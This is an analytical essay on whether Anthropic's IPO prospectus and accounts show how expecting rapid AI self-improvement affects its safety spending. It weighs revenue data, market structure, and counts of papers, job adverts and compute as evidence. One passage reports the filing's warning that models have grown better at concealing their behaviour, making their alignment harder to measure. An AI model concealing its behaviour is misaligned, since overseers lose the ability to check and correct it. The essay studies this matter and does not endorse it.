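But the threat of lawsuits mainly discourages omissions. Investors can sue over a danger the company left out, but seldom over one it listed that never came. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic loses little by adding one more warning to so long a list, so the list is weak evidence of what its managers believe. The filing's description of the business plan is better evidence, because investors are paying for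 that plan.

### What Anthropic told investors

Automated AI research is central to that plan. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) described the plan's core as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves itself, and noted Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Max Tegmark, who chairs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it was a "competitive advantage" (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). But race models show that a firm could sincerely give both messages.

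Anthropic also tells investors that its precautions may slow its gains relative to rivals, which is the trade-off built into race models. But it also presents safety as a way to attract business customers. Demand from those customers can only fund the kinds of safety they notice. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, but has little reason to pay more to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt its competitors just as much.

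Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. When Anthropic writes for recruits and legislators, it has reason to exaggerate both. It gives them the same account of automated research as it gives investors, which makes that account more believable.

A week later Anthropic amended the prospectus to warn that AI-assisted research may improve models faster than the company can develop, test and install safety measures for them, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a large acceleration in its own research in time, and that this could happen again. It said it was considering changing its scaling policy to keep people in charge of developing frontier models. Rijo (2026),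 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted its warning that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic based this warning on the models it expected to build next, and judged that no existing model had met that definition.

Anthropic therefore passes the first of the three tests more clearly than most other firms, at least for the expectation that AI research will speed up sharply. Its long-term contracts suggest that it doesn't expect to lose its business when that happens. Rijo put its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, spread over about two decades. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A firm that saw a 25% chance each year of becoming worthless would have little reason to sign such contracts. They make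 sense if Anthropic expects computing power to be at least as valuable after the discontinuity as before it.

The prospectus also contains unusually direct evidence of an externality. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. At the $965 billion valuation that investment analyst Rolfes examined in June (2026, *Anthropic*), they would bear at most a fifth of the losses from an accident that did $5 trillion of damage, and other people would bear the rest.

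Anthropic's ownership structure gives its managers some freedom to spend on safety anyway. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board. This should protect managers from the stock market deadlines that seem to make other companies less safe. But the structure sets no minimum for safety spending, and it makes the budget depend more on what seven founders believe about the future.

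### How quickly a model loses its value

Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company growing this fast would earn much of its revenue from new products even if sales of its older ones had not fallen, so the figure needs to be compared with earlier sales.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. If the six months are counted back from the end of September, every model on sale in the first quarter counts as an older model by the third. Older models then earned at most 20% of the third quarter's revenue, or $3.4 billion. Sales of the first-quarter models therefore fell by at least 28% in two quarters, while the company's total revenue more than tripled. At that rate, a set of models loses half its sales in about a year, or sooner if the true share of new models is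 well above 80%.

Rolfes similarly estimated that a technical lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a "six- to 12-month half-life", which means it loses 50% to 75% of its value in a year.

Such a short product life can discourage slow safety work even at a firm that expects no discontinuity. Suppose the slow reliability programme in the earlier example improved only one generation of models, whose sales halve every year. At a discount rate of 10%, its return of 4 in year 8 would be worth less than 0.01 today. An outsider who saw a developer reject such a programme could easily think the developer believed superintelligence was imminent, when the cause was an ordinary replacement cycle like that of phones. But this applies only to work that is useless for the next model. A better monitoring system or a way to train models to be honest can stay useful for many generations.

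Customers also stay with a developer for longer than its models last. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold. If the two figures cover comparable periods, those older customers supplied nearly three quarters of third-quarter revenue. Some may have left without this showing in the total, because the rest spent so much more. Still, most of the spending that left old Claude models seems to have moved to new ones rather than to rivals. Even though each product lasts only months, a reputation for reliability could bring in revenue for years in such a market.

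### Whether the leader takes most of the market

In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. TechCrunch obtained the pitch and described it in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. The prediction implies a winner-take-most market, but Anthropic was a start-up seeking billions of dollars and had a strong incentive to make it.

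It doesn't look right so far. Parekh (2026) judged in *AI* that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI "for now". In September OpenAI had claimed the lead with Astra. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its new models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than $5 billion, although a firm that slips behind in a winner-take-most market should lose sales. This is imperfect evidence against such a market, because Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter, large customers take time to switch, and demand for AI was growing so fast that a firm could lose market share and still grow. But customers who pay by usage can move their work without waiting for a subscription to expire, and usage-based charges made up about 83% of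 Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much a leader can gain. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates their lag behind the best closed models on a combined index of benchmarks. Benchmarks may understate this lag, since a model can match a score without being as dependable at long tasks. Rolfes also saw open-weight models closing the gap in June 2026, but thought that the cost of switching suppliers would protect Anthropic for longer than its benchmark scores would.

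The evidence fits a repeated contest better than a single decisive one. Each new model leads for a few months before a rival's model or the maker's own next one replaces it. Firms still gain from launching quickly. If a lead earns $1 billion a month and lasts six months, two extra weeks of testing can cost about $500 million, even though the firm will get another chance to lead within the year. This pressure mainly affects testing before a launch. A firm has less reason to risk everything than it would in a single decisive contest, because it can survive coming second once.

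The expected discontinuity could still end this pattern, because a developer that automated its research first might improve its models so fast that no rival could catch up. According to METR, AI development at Anthropic had already roughly doubled in speed. If that pace continues, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to, but a rival with equally good tools still closes it in three months. The lead becomes permanent only if the rival can't speed up to match, and Anthropic's troubles in the third quarter suggest that its rivals could. That quarter is a poor guide to full automation, however, because people were still directing the research at every company.

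### Costs too broad to reveal a safety budget

The second test is whether Anthropic's safety spending changed, which is much harder to tell from its accounts. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not how much of it goes to safety. The costs reported from the prospectus are also in broad groups. 虎嗅网, for example, put compute and infrastructure at 160% of revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The same chips can serve customers, train the next model and run safety experiments, so we can't work out the share spent on safety from either percentage.

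The figures illustrate how easily two honest observers could disagree about a trend. In the table, safety work takes a hypothetical 5% of computing costs in both periods.

| | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Safety, if it takes 5% of that | $0.37 billion | $0.39 billion |
| Safety as a share of revenue | 8.0% | 2.4% |

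Anthropic would have spent more on safety computing in six months than in the previous year, while safety computing's share of revenue fell by more than two thirds and its share of computing costs stayed the same. Of these three measures, the share of computing costs is the most useful for assessing the claim about discontinuities, because it compares safety with other uses of the same scarce resource, whereas revenue mostly reflects how well Claude sells.

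Staff numbers raise a similar problem. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to 虎嗅网. If safety staff remained a constant share of the workforce, their number per dollar of revenue fell by nearly four fifths without any decision to give safety a lower priority.

The accounts show that Anthropic was not short of money. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Computing power was scarcer. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion renting capacity at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its long contracts. It paid these prices because it had been cautious about buying computing power, as Amodei described in February. They also make safety research more expensive, because the company may have to replace any chip it gives to a slow experiment at the higher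 price. The mines faced much the same choice between safety and production during a boom.

Other developers' filings offer little to compare this with. Parekh noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Its accounts also cover rockets and satellites, and even a separate total for AI research would combine safety with xAI's other research. OpenAI had filed a draft by then, but Parekh did not expect it to list until 2027, and an American company can keep a draft confidential until shortly before it starts selling shares.

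### Counting papers

Researchers can instead classify what the companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024), reviews papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identifies 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and sorts them into nine approaches.

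Most relevantly, they found few or no papers on three kinds of research that they didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue: deliberately building misaligned models to study, safety when many AI systems interact, and "safety by design", meaning new kinds of AI that are safer from the start. Safety by design is clearly long-horizon work, so its neglect fits the claim. But a firm with a long horizon might also neglect it if it had already invested billions of dollars in the existing kind of AI.

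Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a wider definition. They examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and counted 1,178, or about 12%, as safety and reliability research. Company research was concentrating more on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. The 12% includes the universities' papers, so it is not the companies' own safety share.

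The two studies count such different things partly because safety and reliability overlap. A method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it more useful to a law firm and perhaps easier to control. A paper on such a method counts as safety research under a wide definition but as product research under a narrow one. A company could therefore move its researchers from studying superintelligence to fixing problems customers complain about without changing its score on the wide definition.

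Secrecy further distorts safety's share of a company's papers. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, then stops publishing 50 of the others because they would help its rivals. Safety rises from 20% to 40% of its papers, although nobody has done any more safety work. Secrecy can also lower the share, because some of a company's most useful safety work, such as how it detects attackers, may go unpublished to avoid helping them. Counting papers also treats one that took two people a month the same as one that took 20 people a year.

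### Counting job adverts

Job adverts provide earlier evidence than papers, because a company advertises a job before the work begins. Researchers can collect the openings on a company's website each month, label those that concern safety, and divide their number by the total. But this share measures hiring, which can move in the opposite direction from staffing.

A hypothetical company has 100 safety staff and 900 others. In one year half the safety staff resign, roughly the proportion Kokotajlo estimated for OpenAI's AGI safety researchers, and the company advertises 50 jobs to replace them. It advertises another 270 jobs to replace the 10% of other staff who leave and to increase their number by 20%. Safety jobs then make up 16% of the adverts. Even if the company fills every post, safety staff fall from 10% of the workforce to 8.5%, and half of them are new.

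Adverts also miss people who change jobs inside a company. Anthropic's largest known additions to safety work in 2026 were internal transfers, none of which required a public advert. It reassigned at least 250 engineers and other technical staff, assuming the groups don't overlap.

Job titles are no clearer than paper titles. A "reliability engineer" at a software company usually keeps servers running, while a "research engineer" may work entirely on alignment. A search for "safety" would also find jobs moderating abusive content, which protect the public but have little to do with controlling more capable models.

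Staff counts will become less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A team of ten with a large allocation of chips may soon do more than a team of 50 without one. Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at concealing their behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It could then have to spend more to maintain the same level of assurance.

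### Estimating computing power

Outsiders estimate a developer's use of computing power from its reported costs, chip purchases and prices. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training of released models. The rest, several billion dollars, went to experiments and unreleased models.

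That $5 billion included spending on experiments by Superalignment and every other research team. Outsiders can estimate training and serving costs separately because the two leave different evidence, such as the size of a released model or the number of customers. But an alignment experiment can look the same from outside as an attempt to improve a model's coding.

Even someone with access to the internal records would have to decide what counts as safety spending. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power, of which 3 go to experiments on future alignment methods, 5 to monitoring current models, and 20 to training that makes a model both more obedient and more useful. Safety's share is 3%, 8% or 28%, depending on the definition. OpenAI's monitoring is also hard to classify because the monitor's computing use could be recorded as safety, research or an ordinary running cost.

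### Trends the records can support

Counts of papers and job adverts, and estimates of computing, could rise or fall without any change in safety spending, because their biases change over time. Companies alter what they publish, move staff internally after an incident, and hand more research to AI. If the biases stayed the same, these measures could still reveal a trend, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is losing weight.

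The records establish that Anthropic's computing costs and revenue grew rapidly, and that its newest models earned most of its money. Company statements support a rise in Anthropic's short-horizon safety staffing during 2026, but not a rise in its share of all staff. No comparable series exists for long-horizon work, which should fall if the claim is right. The best starting point is the 2024 map of 80 papers. Repeating it with the same definitions could at least show whether the mix of safety work had moved away from slow research, provided the companies also disclosed how much of that work they had held back.

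Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic told investors at length what they might lose but told everyone else very little, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus. To test whether expecting a discontinuity shapes safety spending, such a document would need to report the staff time and computing power used each quarter for safety work on current models, safety research not expected to be useful for several years, and all other research. Auditors would have to check the classification, since a company could otherwise improve its figures by relabelling product work as safety.
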